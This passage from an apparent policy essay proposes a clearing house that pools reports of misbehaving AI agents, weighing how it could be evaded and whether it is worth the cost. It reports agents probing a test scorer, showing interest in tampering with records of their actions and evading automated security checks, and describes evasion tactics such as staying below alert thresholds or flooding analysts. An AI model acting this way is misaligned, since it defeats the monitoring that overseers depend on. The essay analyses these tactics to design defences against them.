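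The July agents behaved similarly toward the program that scored their tests. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. At least 20% of the agents in their transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people. These findings make fixed, automatic thresholds look risky, though they don't show that agents would try to evade a clearing house.

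Several design choices would make evasion harder:

- Keep exact thresholds where agents can't read them, and vary them unpredictably.
- Use tests that look for different things, so that spreading activity out to avoid one makes it more visible to another.
- Add up small signals over months as well as days.
- Examine a random sample of reports that triggered no alert.

Random checks are useful because agents can't avoid them by staying below a threshold. If a scheme produces 40 reports that fall below the threshold and analysts examine a random 2% of all reports, they have a 55% chance of examining at least one from the scheme. They might still fail to recognize it, but if they relied on the threshold alone, they wouldn't examine any of the 40.

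Keeping a rule secret prevents members from judging it. The clearing house could publish the list of behaviors to report, keep the alert settings private and let an outside auditor inspect them.

### Flooding the pool

The opposite tactic is to create so many alerts that nobody finds the important one. Suppose analysts can review 100 alerts a week and usually receive 50. If agents trigger another 950, and analysts choose which to review at random, a real alert has only a 10% chance of being reviewed that week.

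Limiting the analyst time any one source can take would help. If all 950 of the other alerts came through one member and the limit were 10 reviews, analysts would still have time for all 50 ordinary alerts. The clearing house should keep the unreviewed alerts, because the member may really be under attack, and investigate the sudden rise itself. It should also verify who is sending reports and group near-identical ones.

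A flood of reports spread over hundreds of real members would be harder to contain. The clearing house could then prioritize reports supported by a second organization's records, but it would react more slowly to a victim that has only its own records.

### Could it cost more attention than it saves?

Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown that early-detection systems for disease were useful, and that building them and investigating false alarms could cost a lot. The same objection applies to a clearing house for AI. People who answer its questions have less time to watch their own agents, and OpenAI already held the most important early signs in July.

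By the earlier estimate, 2,000 deployers and the clearing house would together spend 78,000 hours a year on reports. If each early warning saved victims 5,000 hours of investigation and repair on average, the system would need to provide about 16 a year to break even. Automatic forms that cut the reporting work by two-thirds would reduce that to about five. The 5,000-hour figure is a guess, although FireEye's 100 investigators in 2020 would have worked that many hours in little more than a week.

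Hours are an incomplete measure of harm. *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* compares seven detection methods by the lives, years of healthy life and money at stake, so a method gets more credit for an alert that prevents more harm. A clearing house could similarly give more weight to a warning that protects a hospital than to one that protects a forum from spam.

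A one-year trial could test the objection. The organizers would plant 100 cases and record whether the pool or a member's own monitoring recognized each one first. They would also track the hours spent, the real warnings that members acted on, and how quickly members responded to their own alerts before and after joining. The results would strongly support the objection if the pool was first in only a few cases, useful warnings fell well short of the break-even number, and members became slower to respond to their own alerts. The money would then do more good if members spent it on their own monitoring.

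Supporters could reply that preventing one disaster would justify many years of investigating mostly false alerts. That argument is reasonable, but only if the planted cases show that the system can detect that kind of disaster early enough to stop it.
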